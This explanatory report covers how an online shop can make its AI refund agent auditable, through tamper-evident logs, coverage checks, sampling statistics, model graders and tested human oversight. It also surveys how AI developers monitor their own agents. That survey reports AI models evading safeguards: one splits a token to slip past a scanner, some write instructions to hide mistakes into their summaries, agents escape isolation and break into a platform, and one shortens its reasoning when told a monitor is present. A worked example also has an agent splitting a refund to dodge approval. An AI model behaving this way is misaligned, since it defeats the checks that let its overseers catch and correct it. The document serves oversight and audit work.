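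The conventions leave messages and system instructions out of the record unless the operator chooses to include them, because they are likely to contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the shop's trace would lack the text of the complaint, which an investigator needs to tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction the customer had hidden. The conventions for running an agent also have no field for human approval, so the shop would have to add one.

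OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions have moved to a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August.

Products that claim to follow the conventions vary widely. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked several of them by his own judgement. Some use different field names, one stores every number as text, and another attaches tool calls to the parent record when each should have its own. Groves warns that a mismatched name can make a dashboard show zero without any error message. At the shop, "0 payments without approval" could mean that the script is reading an empty field. The shop can test this by adding a fake violation to a test copy of the log and checking whether the script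 reports it.

### Making later changes detectable

A tamper-evident log lets other people detect when an entry has been changed, though it doesn't prevent the change. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. If someone changes "€340" to "€34", the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different entry with the same hash. Before hashing, the software has to write each entry in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. Otherwise "340" and "340.00" would produce different hashes for the same payment.

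A hash stored next to its entry gives little protection, because anyone who can edit the entry can replace the hash too. The next step is to chain the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, followed by entry *n*)

A change to entry 100 now changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 101, and so on to the end of the log. This exposes a clumsy edit, but a determined insider can recalculate every later hash. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype checked about 126,000 entries a second on a laptop. At that speed, the insider could recalculate the shop's 720,000 entries for the quarter in about six seconds. The chain is useful against insiders only if somebody outside their control has a copy of the last hash.

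A chain is also awkward when the shop wants to prove something about one entry. To connect entry 100 to the last hash, the checker needs every later entry, which concern other customers. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs.

Suppose the log has only four entries: a request for approval (A), the approval (B), the payment (C) and the message to the customer (D). The software hashes each entry, hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same with C's and D's, and then hashes the two results together to produce the root. To prove that the payment is in the log without showing the other three entries, the shop provides entry C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes the combined hash of A and B together with that result, and compares the final value with the root.

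Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one of the shop's 720,000 entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the insurer asks about 280 large payments with 12 entries each, the proofs total about 2.2 megabytes, even if the shop sends each one separately.

Digital signatures show where an entry came from. The signer uses a secret key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. The employee who approves a refund and the payment service that pays it should each have their own key, and the agent should have access to neither. If one server holds all the keys, anyone who controls it can forge both the approval and the payment confirmation.

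Finally, the shop deposits the root with somebody it doesn't control, such as a time-stamping service, a public log or its insurer. Anyone can then recalculate the root from the shop's log and compare it with the deposited copy. The deposit is only 32 bytes and contains no customer data.

The interval between deposits determines how long an insider has to rewrite the log unnoticed. With quarterly deposits, an insider could alter the record of a payment from the first week up to twelve weeks later, while daily deposits reduce that window to at most a day. The shop records about 8,000 entries a day, so a proof within one day's tree takes 13 hashes. Connecting that day's root to a single root for the quarter's 90 days takes another 7, so the total is still 20.

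Brömme points out that immediate deposits cost more and expose more metadata, while batching weakens the evidence of timing. If the shop deposited a root for every case, a competitor watching a public log could count its refunds. Recipients should compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two complete logs and give the insurer the root of one and the auditor the root of the other.

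### What an intact log proves

People readily trust a log that passes all these checks, perhaps too much. Brömme's paper is mainly an attempt to prevent this by listing what each mechanism supports, what it depends on and what it leaves open. The table adapts part of that list.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What must also be true | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form and hash | The entry is the same one that the software hashed | The operator still has the entry, and the standard form never varies | That the entry is true |
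| Deposit with an outside party | The hash existed by the time of the deposit | Outsiders can check the deposit for themselves | Exactly when the event happened |
| Signature | Somebody used a particular key | The owner protected the key, and it belongs to the person named | The signer's honesty or intention |
| Recorded approval | Somebody recorded a decision under a stated policy | A checker can verify the approver's authority | That the approver understood the case |
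| References to earlier entries | The order in which the system placed the entries | Somebody controls the numbering and can see gaps | What caused what |
| Recording by a logger | The event passed through the logger | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | That all relevant events passed through it |

A record can be false even if nobody has altered it. Suppose a customer claims that a working coffee machine is broken, and the agent writes "defect confirmed" without asking for a photograph. The record's hash will still match, because the software hashed a false statement and nobody has changed it since.

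A signed action can still break the rules. An employee who may approve refunds of up to €500 could sign one for €2,000. The signature would be valid, so a payment service that checks only for a signature would pay the refund.

A log with daily deposits can omit events. If the voucher tool doesn't write to the log, the agent can hand out vouchers for months while every root matches. Brömme also warns that an operator could deposit only the harmless records.

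To keep such distinctions clear, Brömme proposes that each claim about a record state the event, the property, the mechanism, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it addresses. The shop could state that employee 14's approval of the €340 refund for the coffee machine has not changed since 10 June, because it matches the root deposited that day. The claim assumes that nobody else had the employee's key. It addresses the threat of someone later altering or denying the approval, but doesn't establish that the refund was deserved.

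This is more useful to an insurer than the words "cryptographically verified" on the front of an audit package. It is also more work, though a small operator could write the statement once for each type of entry and reuse it. Brömme's model is a conceptual draft that nobody has yet tested in a running system.

### Finding what is missing

Hashing can't recover an event that nobody recorded, so the first remedy is to record events where the agent can't interfere. A misbehaving or confused agent may log its own actions badly. At the shop, the payment service and the approvals database should therefore write their own entries as they act. If every tool call has to pass through a gateway, the gateway can log each call before forwarding it, whatever the agent writes elsewhere.

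The operator then has to choose what happens when the logger fails. If the payment service stops paying until logging works again, some customers wait for their money. If it keeps paying, some payments will be missing from the log, as happened during the six hours on 9 June when the shop's logging was down. A sensible compromise might be to hold payments above €200 and let smaller ones through, since the bank's records will still show them.

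Brömme proposes a list of events that operators must always record, including privileged tool calls, access to outside systems, exceptions to policy, and requests for approval, whether granted or refused. Refusals are easy to overlook, but if the log contains only granted requests, nobody can see that the agent asked three employees in turn until one agreed.

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. If the gateway numbers each call in order before forwarding it, a log that contains 41,872 and 41,874 but not 41,873 is missing an entry. Deleting the most recent entries leaves no gap, so each deposit should include the latest number along with the root. Sequence numbers can't reveal actions that never reached the gateway, because those actions were never numbered.

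Independent systems can help with that. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as

*C* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of events that should be in the log and *M* is the number of those that are. Suppose the bank's records for 9 June show 520 refunds, and the traces contain 390 of them. Coverage is 390/520, or 75%. If the shop took *N* from its own traces, it would compare 390 with 390 and report 100%. The comparison should run in both directions, because a payment in the traces that is missing from the bank's records is also a problem.

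Each outside system reveals only one kind of omission. The bank has no record of refused refunds, so its records can't show that the traces of 200 refusals are missing. The shop could check for those by counting the complaints that arrived through its website. To check for missing voucher traces, it would need a third comparison, with the checkout system that accepts vouchers.

Even full coverage includes only events somebody knew to expect. If a developer gives the agent a forgotten test account with a second payment provider, neither the gateway nor the main bank account will show what happens there. This is another reason for the shop to keep its list of every route money can leave by.

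### What Soei found in coding agents' logs

Little published evidence compares operators' records with what agents accomplished. Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, provide some for coding agents. Their system, Soei, reads an unmodified agent's transcripts, matches each request with its result, removes sensitive content, and writes the rest to a hash-chained log. It treats an agent's report that a task is finished as an unverified claim and looks for a separate check made after the agent's last edit.

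A prototype was applied to 45 sessions of real work by one developer between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 20,577 tool calls. An episode runs from one human prompt to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 episodes. The prototype classified 224 of these (25.1%) as ending without any check after the last edit.

The program's rules for recognising a check can be wrong, so the first author inspected samples by hand. The program was right in 25 of 30 sampled episodes it labelled unverified and in 29 of 30 it labelled verified. After correcting for these errors, Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes ended unverified, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also marked 322 tasks as completed after editing. For 186 of them (57.8%), the program found no check between the last edit and the completion mark.

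The first version of the program put the unverified share at 42.1%, which was too high because it missed many of the ways the agent checked its work, such as running the changed script or opening a page in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. A measurement that doesn't count the methods agents actually use to check their work will therefore overstate the unverified share.

"Verified" here means only that a check ran. The prototype doesn't record whether the check passed, so an agent that ran a test, saw it fail and stopped would count as having verified its work. But the developer may have tested some of the "unverified" code by hand, outside the transcript. The data come from one person using one product, and the person who checked the labels also helped design the system. Khan and Kumar K S present the figures as pilot results and don't claim they hold for other teams.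 The gap's existence seems well supported, but its size elsewhere is unknown.

The log took up about 20% as much space as the original transcripts, and the prototype checked all 42,398 entries in a third of a second. It detected a change that the researchers made to one entry in the middle, but an attacker who also recalculated the later hashes would be harder to detect. The prototype built its log from transcripts that had been on the developer's workstation for up to five months, and its hashes can't show whether anyone changed a transcript during that time.

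For the shop, the most useful idea in Soei is to store a report of success separately from the evidence for it. When the agent reports "Refund completed", the evidence is the bank's confirmation. A status page could wait for both before showing the refund as complete.

### Whether to keep the agent's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and an investigator will want to read it. When the agent splits a €340 refund to avoid the approval limit, its reasoning might include "Approval takes too long, so I will split this." The tool calls alone would show the split, but not whether the agent was avoiding the approval rule or had found two faulty items on the order.

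But a model's stated reasoning is generated text, like its answers, and may leave out things that influenced the action. An agent that refuses instalments more often to people with foreign surnames could give order history as the reason every time. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit more. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they show only that the text is unchanged.

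Written reasoning is therefore good grounds for suspicion when an agent states a plan to avoid approval and then carries it out, but a harmless explanation is weak evidence of innocence. A reviewer can check facts mentioned in the reasoning against the rest of the trace. For example, if the agent wrote that the customer had sent a photograph, the inputs should include one.

The shop can test whether a detail, such as the customer's surname, influenced a decision by running the case many times with and without that detail changed and comparing the decisions. This can reveal an influence that does not appear in the model's reasoning. The test works only while the shop has access to the same model and configuration, and it needs enough runs to distinguish a real effect from the model's ordinary variation.

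Soei leaves reasoning, prompts and messages out of its log by default. That protects privacy, but it would also leave out the sentence about splitting the payment. The shop would do better to keep the reasoning separately for a limited period, with restricted access, and label it as the agent's own explanation.

### Storage, secrets and deletion

Storage is rarely the main expense. At 2,000 bytes an entry, the shop's traces take up about 1.4 gigabytes a quarter, and the hashes for the whole Merkle tree add about 46 megabytes. A 2-megabyte photograph in each of the 60,000 cases would add 120 gigabytes. ISO/IEC's draft also warns that logging can slow a system down, which matters more for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a minute than for one that handles refunds.

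Sensitive content is a more serious problem. Customers write more than they need to in complaints, and a message about a broken heater may mention a sick child. Agents can also add secrets to the record. In 16 of the 45 coding sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found a total of 1,326 records with strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Only 44 were in the developer's prompts, while 654 were in the agent's messages and 628 in its tool calls, because agents repeated secrets and passed them into commands. Most matches were uncertain, but 208 closely fitted the format of real access tokens, and these came from five different tokens.

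The software should check each entry for secrets before writing it, because removing one from a chained log later breaks the chain. Soei does this and also discards most text, and a scan of its finished log found no matches. Scanners that rely on known patterns will miss a password in an unusual form, so it is safer to give the agent access through a service that never shows it the password. If a secret gets into the log, the operator should replace the secret at once, since deleting the entry won't remove copies made elsewhere.

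The operator can fulfil its deletion duties and still keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed by keeping personal content out of the log. The shop could store the complaint text separately and log only its hash. After six months, it deletes the text, and all the remaining hashes still match. If the text is short, such as a postcode, someone could recover it by hashing every postcode and comparing the results. The software should therefore add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text.

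The remaining entries are enough to check Claim 1, but nobody can repeat the review for Claim 2 once the complaints are gone. The entries may still count as personal data, because the shop can connect an order number to a customer.

A planned deletion can look like a cover-up a year later, so the shop should log each deletion with its date and the rule that required it. It should also suspend deletion for any case under dispute or investigation.

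The log store is also an attractive target for thieves. It contains the complaints and home addresses of tens of thousands of customers, and a fraudster could learn from it which stories the agent accepted. Tamper evidence doesn't protect against theft, because copying the log doesn't change it. The services that write entries should be unable to read old ones, and staff should be able to open only the cases they need. The shop should also record every read of the log somewhere the log's administrator can't edit.

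## Measuring behaviour while the agent is in use

A log that nobody can alter without detection lets the shop establish what happened in any one case. The insurer also wants to know how often the agent goes wrong and whether that rate is changing. The shop can collect this evidence in four ways, each of which misses some kinds of error.

| Evidence | At the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
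| A check on every action | A script compares every payment with the approvals | Harm spread over several actions, and anything that takes judgement |
| A graded sample of traces | Reviewers judge 2,000 random decisions a month | Rare errors, and errors that leave no mark in the trace |
| Fixed tests, repeated on a schedule | Every Monday the agent handles the same 500 recorded complaints, with the payment tool switched off | Situations nobody recorded, and an agent that recognises the test |
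| Planted faults | A manager slips false requests into the approval queue | Kinds of fault nobody thought of planting |

Claim 1 is well suited to checking every action, which eliminates sampling error. The result could still be wrong if records are missing or the script's rules are flawed. For example, the agent might open a second order number for a replacement part and pay €170 on each. The script totals payments separately for each order number, so it would not flag these payments, but anyone who read the two traces together would see the problem.

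For Claim 2, reading all 20,000 decisions in a month, at six minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, so the shop reads a sample.

The Monday tests are useful because they use the same 500 complaints every week. If the agent got 4 wrong last week and gets 15 wrong today, the cause is probably in the agent or something its vendor did, not a new kind of customer. A model can answer the same complaint differently on two runs, so the shop should first run the whole set a few times without changing anything to learn how much the score varies. The tests also become less reliable over time, because people who edit the prompt get to know the complaints and the score starts to improve faster than the agent does.

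### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the agent's real error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 1 − *c*, where *c* is the confidence the shop wants:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, the error rate is below 10% after 29 clean cases, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same upper limits. The 95% confidence means that if the shop used this method every month, its limit would be below the true error rate in at most 5% of months.

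Errors in the sample raise the upper bound. If reviewers find 2 wrong refunds in 600, the observed rate is 0.33%, a third of the limit in Claim 2, but the upper bound is about 1.05%. Srivastava counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the upper bound is no higher than a threshold the operator set before the test. Claim 2 is unresolved under that rule, although nothing suggests it is false.

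| Errors found | Cases needed for a bound below 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A shop that keeps reading cases until the result passes will pass a bad agent more than 5% of the time. So it shouldn't read another 28 cases just because two errors in 628 would have been enough. It should choose the sample size beforehand or use a method that allows for checking the result repeatedly.

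A good agent is also likely to fail a test on a small sample. An agent with a true error rate of 0.8% meets Claim 2, yet has only a 9% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. Reviewers would need about 7,000 cases to support the claim for an agent with an observed rate of 0.8%, so the shop may find it cheaper to improve the agent.

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a claim of the form "at most 1%". Srivastava's worked example uses two-sided intervals, which are wider. With no failures in 25 forced requests, the upper limit is 11.3% by the one-sided method and 13.7% by the two-sided method, so an operator should state which it used.

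### Dependent cases and skewed samples

The formula treats each case as a separate trial. Refunds often come in groups, because one faulty batch of coffee machines can produce 20 nearly identical complaints. An agent that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the other 19 correctly too, and the reviewers learn less from them than from 20 unrelated complaints. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

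1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the size of a group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within it. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 299 clean cases then count as about 103, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.9%.

The 40 forced requests behind Claim 1 are an extreme case because the payment service runs the same code each time. Sending one request 40 times therefore tests it roughly once. Treating the 40 refusals as independent trials would put the failure rate below about 7%, which sounds alarming for a payment limit, but that calculation doesn't apply here. The test is more informative if the requests differ, for example in currency, number of payments and state of the order.

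An unrepresentative sample is a worse problem, because reading more cases doesn't fix it. Suppose the reviewers sample only refunds that the agent paid, and the agent gets 0.3% of those wrong. It also refuses one customer in ten, and 8% of the refusals are wrong. The real error rate is 1.07%, which is above the limit, but the reviewers' estimate tends to get closer to 0.3% as they read more cases.

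Missing traces can skew a sample in the same way, since whatever broke the logging may also have affected the agent's behaviour. If reviewers draw 600 cases and cannot find the traces for 6, they shouldn't substitute other cases. They can report the result twice, counting the 6 as right and then as wrong. If the other 594 cases contain 2 errors, the sample's error rate is between 0.33% and 1.33%.

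A random sample of 600 refunds contains only about 18 large ones, so the shop may want to examine more of them. It can draw 300 large and 600 small refunds separately, as long as it weights the results by their real shares, 3% and 97%. If it pools the 900 cases without weighting them, large refunds count for eleven times as much as they should.

### Grading by another model

A second model can read 10,000 traces overnight. It will also make mistakes, of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of wrong refunds that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct refunds that it leaves alone. If the shop knows both, it can correct the flagged rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

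true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 2.5% of cases. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 0.005 / 0.88, or about 0.6%. In a batch of 10,000 refunds, about 57 would be wrong, of which the grader would flag 51, and 9,943 would be correct, of which it would flag 199. About four out of five flags would therefore be false alarms, and without the correction the shop would report an error rate more than four times the corrected estimate.

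The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on the specificity, which the shop has to estimate too.

| Specificity | Estimated true error rate, with 2.5% flagged and 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0% |
| 98.0% | 0.57% |
| 98.5% | 1.13% |
| 99.0% | 1.69% |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity separates a perfect agent from one that breaks Claim 2. To estimate specificity to within half a point, people would have to judge about 3,000 correct refunds, which is more than the monthly sample of 2,000 they would read to check Claim 2 directly.

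A grader's accuracy can also fall sharply on particular cases. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes a comparison that METR reported from an incident with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The monitoring model flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's written reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Reasoning that justifies an action can apparently mislead a grader. This is one incident, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of general sensitivity. But if the shop's grader caught only 50% of wrong refunds instead of 90%, the same 2.5% flag rate would mean an error rate of 1.04%. The shop should test its grader both with and without the refund agent's explanations.

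A better use of the grader is to decide which traces people read. From the batch of 10,000, reviewers could read all 250 flagged cases and a random 750 of the 9,750 others. Suppose they confirm 51 errors among the flagged cases and find none among the 750. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound of about 39 errors among all the unflagged cases, so the batch contains at most about 90 errors, or 0.9%. That supports Claim 2 for the batch with 1,000 readings, and the result no longer depends on the grader's specificity. If the reviewers find an error among the 750, the bound rises above 1% and they have to read more cases, following a plan they made in advance.

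### Watching for change without false alarms

A monthly estimate can come weeks after the agent gets worse, so the shop would like to check every day. If it applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each day's new cases, and the agent is exactly at the limit, the shop has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. After several false alarms, staff soon stop investigating.

An e-process avoids this by working like a bet against the claim. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time reviewers judge a randomly chosen decision, the shop multiplies the stake by 3 if the decision was wrong and by about 0.98 if it was right. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at an error rate of 3%, which the shop wants to catch, divided by its probability at the permitted 1% (0.03/0.01 and 0.97/0.99).

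If the real rate is 1%, the stake stays level on average, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1. At lower rates it tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. The shop can therefore check every evening and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

Suppose reviewers judge 67 decisions a day after the switch to model B:

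| Day | Wrong decisions that day | Stake in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 32.5 (alarm) |

If the real error rate is 3%, an alarm goes off after about 230 reviewed decisions on average, or three to four days. By then the shop has lost roughly €2,000 more than usual, well within the €20,000 it decided it could bear.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it is slow to detect changes smaller than the one the shop bet on. The stake tends to shrink at any error rate below about 1.8%, so a rise to 1.5% could go unnoticed until the monthly estimate. Second, a long period with few errors leaves the stake close to zero. After 2,000 decisions at an error rate of 0.5%, the method would take more than a month to raise an alarm about a jump to 3%.

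The shop can solve the second problem by starting again from 1 every month and after every change of model. However, each restart brings a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with twelve restarts the chance of at least one over a year is as much as 46%. Raising the alarm level to 100 seems worthwhile, because it cuts the yearly chance to about 11% and delays a true alarm by less than two days.

### Testing the monitors and the reviewers

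All of this depends on working alerts and on employees who read what they approve. Srivastava gives no credit for human oversight until somebody has measured it by planting errors among real cases at a realistic workload. The test measures how many errors reviewers catch, how often they follow a wrong recommendation, how often they block a correct action and how quickly they escalate a problem. Srivastava treats the claim of oversight as refuted if a reviewer has no power to block or reverse the action.

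The shop receives about 20 approval requests a day. Over a month, a manager could add 30 false ones, such as a request to refund €340 on an order that cost €34. If employees catch 24, the observed rate is 80%, but the shop can be 95% confident only that the real rate is above about 64%. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the results are perfect. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a monitor passes all ten drills, but the lower limit on its success rate is only 69%.

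The payment service has to refuse the planted requests even if an employee approves them, and they have to be left out of the error rate. The manager could also list the planted requests in advance and deposit the list's hash with the insurer, so that an employee who approved a bad refund couldn't later claim it was part of the test. Thirty planted requests among 600 real ones is probably about the limit, because employees who keep finding them read more carefully than they would in an ordinary month.

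Automated monitors also need to be tested. An engineer can add an unapproved payment to a test copy of the records, or stop the logging for ten minutes, and time how long a person takes to respond.

Detecting a failure does not contain it unless someone also acts on it effectively. Srivastava therefore multiplies three probabilities: that the monitor detects a failure, that somebody then acts in time, and that the action works. With 90%, 80% and 90%, the shop would contain about 65% of failures. If the bank transfers money within seconds and the alert goes out the next morning, nobody can act in time, so it would contain none of these failures, however well the monitor detects them.

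### What developers monitor in their own agents

In 2026, three of the companies that build the most capable agents published accounts of how they monitor the agents they run internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) discusses an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Unlike earlier models, which gave up when they hit a restriction, it often kept trying. During one task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so no single piece of text contained what the scanner was looking for.

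OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reads the model's full sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The post gives no counts and no figures for coverage, alert rates or detection delay. OpenAI also notes that the model may not have misbehaved again in every replay, so a replay without an alert might have contained nothing to detect.

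A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators.

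OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of when the system flags a problem, not of when the model begins to misbehave. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the target is for staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

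OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), dated 29 October, describes a later version of the system. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that its first detectors do not flag, because it is still assessing whether those detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This is like having the shop's reviewers read some unflagged refunds.

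A monitoring system can catch less in practice than its stated coverage suggests. The system takes in all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but Diario TI reports that alerts to people are switched off for that traffic, and that other alerts work only in office hours, except those for frontier training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, tested the previous version and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

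OpenAI measured how quickly its current monitors respond by replaying its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents broke into Hugging Face in the real attack. As Diario TI points out, this is the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. One would also expect a monitor redesigned after an incident to catch that incident. A real case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

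Published alert rates are harder to interpret than they look. Long-running agents write summaries so they can continue their work later, and some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol included instructions to hide mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training and 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

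The same overview warns that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's, so fewer flags could mean better behaviour, a less sensitive monitor, or both. OpenAI's other tests suggest better behaviour, but the flag counts cannot confirm this until somebody measures the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model. A capable agent may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra may disproportionately shorten its written reasoning when told that a monitor is present.

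Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. The company says most high-risk internal use happens in settings it monitors, but Diario TI found no published percentages. In its share-offering document of 26 October, Anthropic concedes that monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Diario TI reports that one of their criticisms was that human review ran days behind.

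Some of Anthropic's traffic is sampled for review at a rate of only 0.2%, and several serious incidents in cybersecurity tests occurred in that traffic. At that rate, each transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of review. A problem would have to occur in about 1,500 transcripts before the sample had a 95% chance of including one of them. Such a sample can estimate the rate of a common fault, but it is very unlikely to catch a rare and severe one.

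Anthropic then searched for such incidents, and its search shows how easily a count can leave out relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August a fourth case, from January, turned up in that set. Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that this search flagged.

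The wider search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a small test. Even if they were independent, finding all four would only put a lower bound of 47% on the search's detection rate. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they probably provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

Google DeepMind proposes judging monitoring by its coverage, detection ability and response time, which are the figures an outsider would want. According to Diario TI, a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, and the company attributes most of the flagged events to misunderstandings or overeagerness. Google DeepMind also runs a live monitor on its Gemini Spark agent. Diario TI found no detailed account of which other measures are in use, and no published outside review.

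For individual incidents, the known delays between the event and its discovery vary enormously:

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a model in training reaches the internet, September | 15 minutes |
| OpenAI: an internal model uses access keys it found in public code, 15 May | 10 days |
| OpenAI: an internal model writes stray instructions into its own summaries, 18 July | 22 days |
| Anthropic: a model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days |
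| Anthropic: a model gains access to an outside system, January | About 7 months |

The 15-minute case happened under OpenAI's expanded monitoring, and the longer delays mostly date from before the companies widened their searches, so detection may well have become faster. But the table can include only incidents that have been found. Searching further back adds incidents with long delays, so the average delay can rise even when a company is getting better at finding incidents.

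## Assembling the audit package when a request arrives

In November, the shop's insurer widens its earlier question about June and asks for evidence about every refund above €200 from April to June. The policy gives the shop ten working days to respond. The shop has the traces, the evidence register and months of measurements, but they sit in several systems and make sense mainly to people who already know the agent. The shop has to assemble them into a package that someone unfamiliar with the agent can check.

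### What goes into the package

| Item | Purpose | Sign that it is inadequate | When to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and scope | Fixes the question that the package answers | "All relevant records", with no dates or definitions | Always |
| System description and owner | Shows which agent this is, what it may do and who answers for it | No mention of a second copy of the agent, or an owner who has left the company | Always |
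| Configuration records for the period | Show what was running on each day | Only today's versions, or days without a record | Always |
| Claims and their current status | Show what the evidence should support, and whether it does | Every claim "supported", with no date or limits | Always |
| Changes | Show which evidence went out of date, and when | A new model with no new test | Always, if only to say there were none |
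| Declared gaps | Show what is missing, and why | An empty list | Always |
| Integrity proofs | Let the reader check the records against hashes held outside the shop | Hashes that the shop first computed last week | Always |
| Signed statement of responsibility | Names a person who answers for accuracy and completeness | A signature from a vendor or a software tool | Always |
| Test results with denominators | Show how often the agent or a control failed | "99% accurate", with no number of cases | When a claim depends on a measurement |
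| Traces | Show what happened in each case | Final outcomes only, or a selection that nobody can repeat | When the request concerns particular actions |
| Approvals and exceptions | Show who allowed what, and which alerts staff dismissed | No refused requests anywhere | When a claim depends on approval |
| Incidents and repairs | Show what went wrong and whether the repair worked | A repair marked "done", with no later test | When an incident falls in the period or prompted the request |
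| Control tests | Show that a limit holds when somebody tries to break it | A long run of ordinary cases, presented as a test | When a claim depends on a control |
| Earlier audit findings | Show weaknesses that the operator already knew about | Findings marked "closed", with no evidence | When somebody has examined the same claim before |

The insurer's request needs nearly everything in the table, because Claim 1 depends on approvals, the payment service's limit and the daily match. A business customer who asks only whether the shop has changed the model since May needs just the items marked "always", which might fill three pages.

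Each claim needs one status for the audit period and another for today. Claim 1 may have held throughout June and failed in October, and an insurer deciding whether to renew the policy will care about both.

An empty list of gaps usually means that nobody looked, since at least a few of the 720,000 log entries a quarter have probably gone missing. The list is easier to believe if the shop also names the comparisons it made. Repairs need similar care because, as Brömme points out, a repair record shows only that somebody documented the repair, not whether it reduced the risk.

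The signed statement stops an operator from blaming its suppliers for a bad package. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, holds each provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its package, even when an assessor or an outside tool supplied the information. It no longer lets assessors submit applications for providers, because the practice caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

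### A record of one decision

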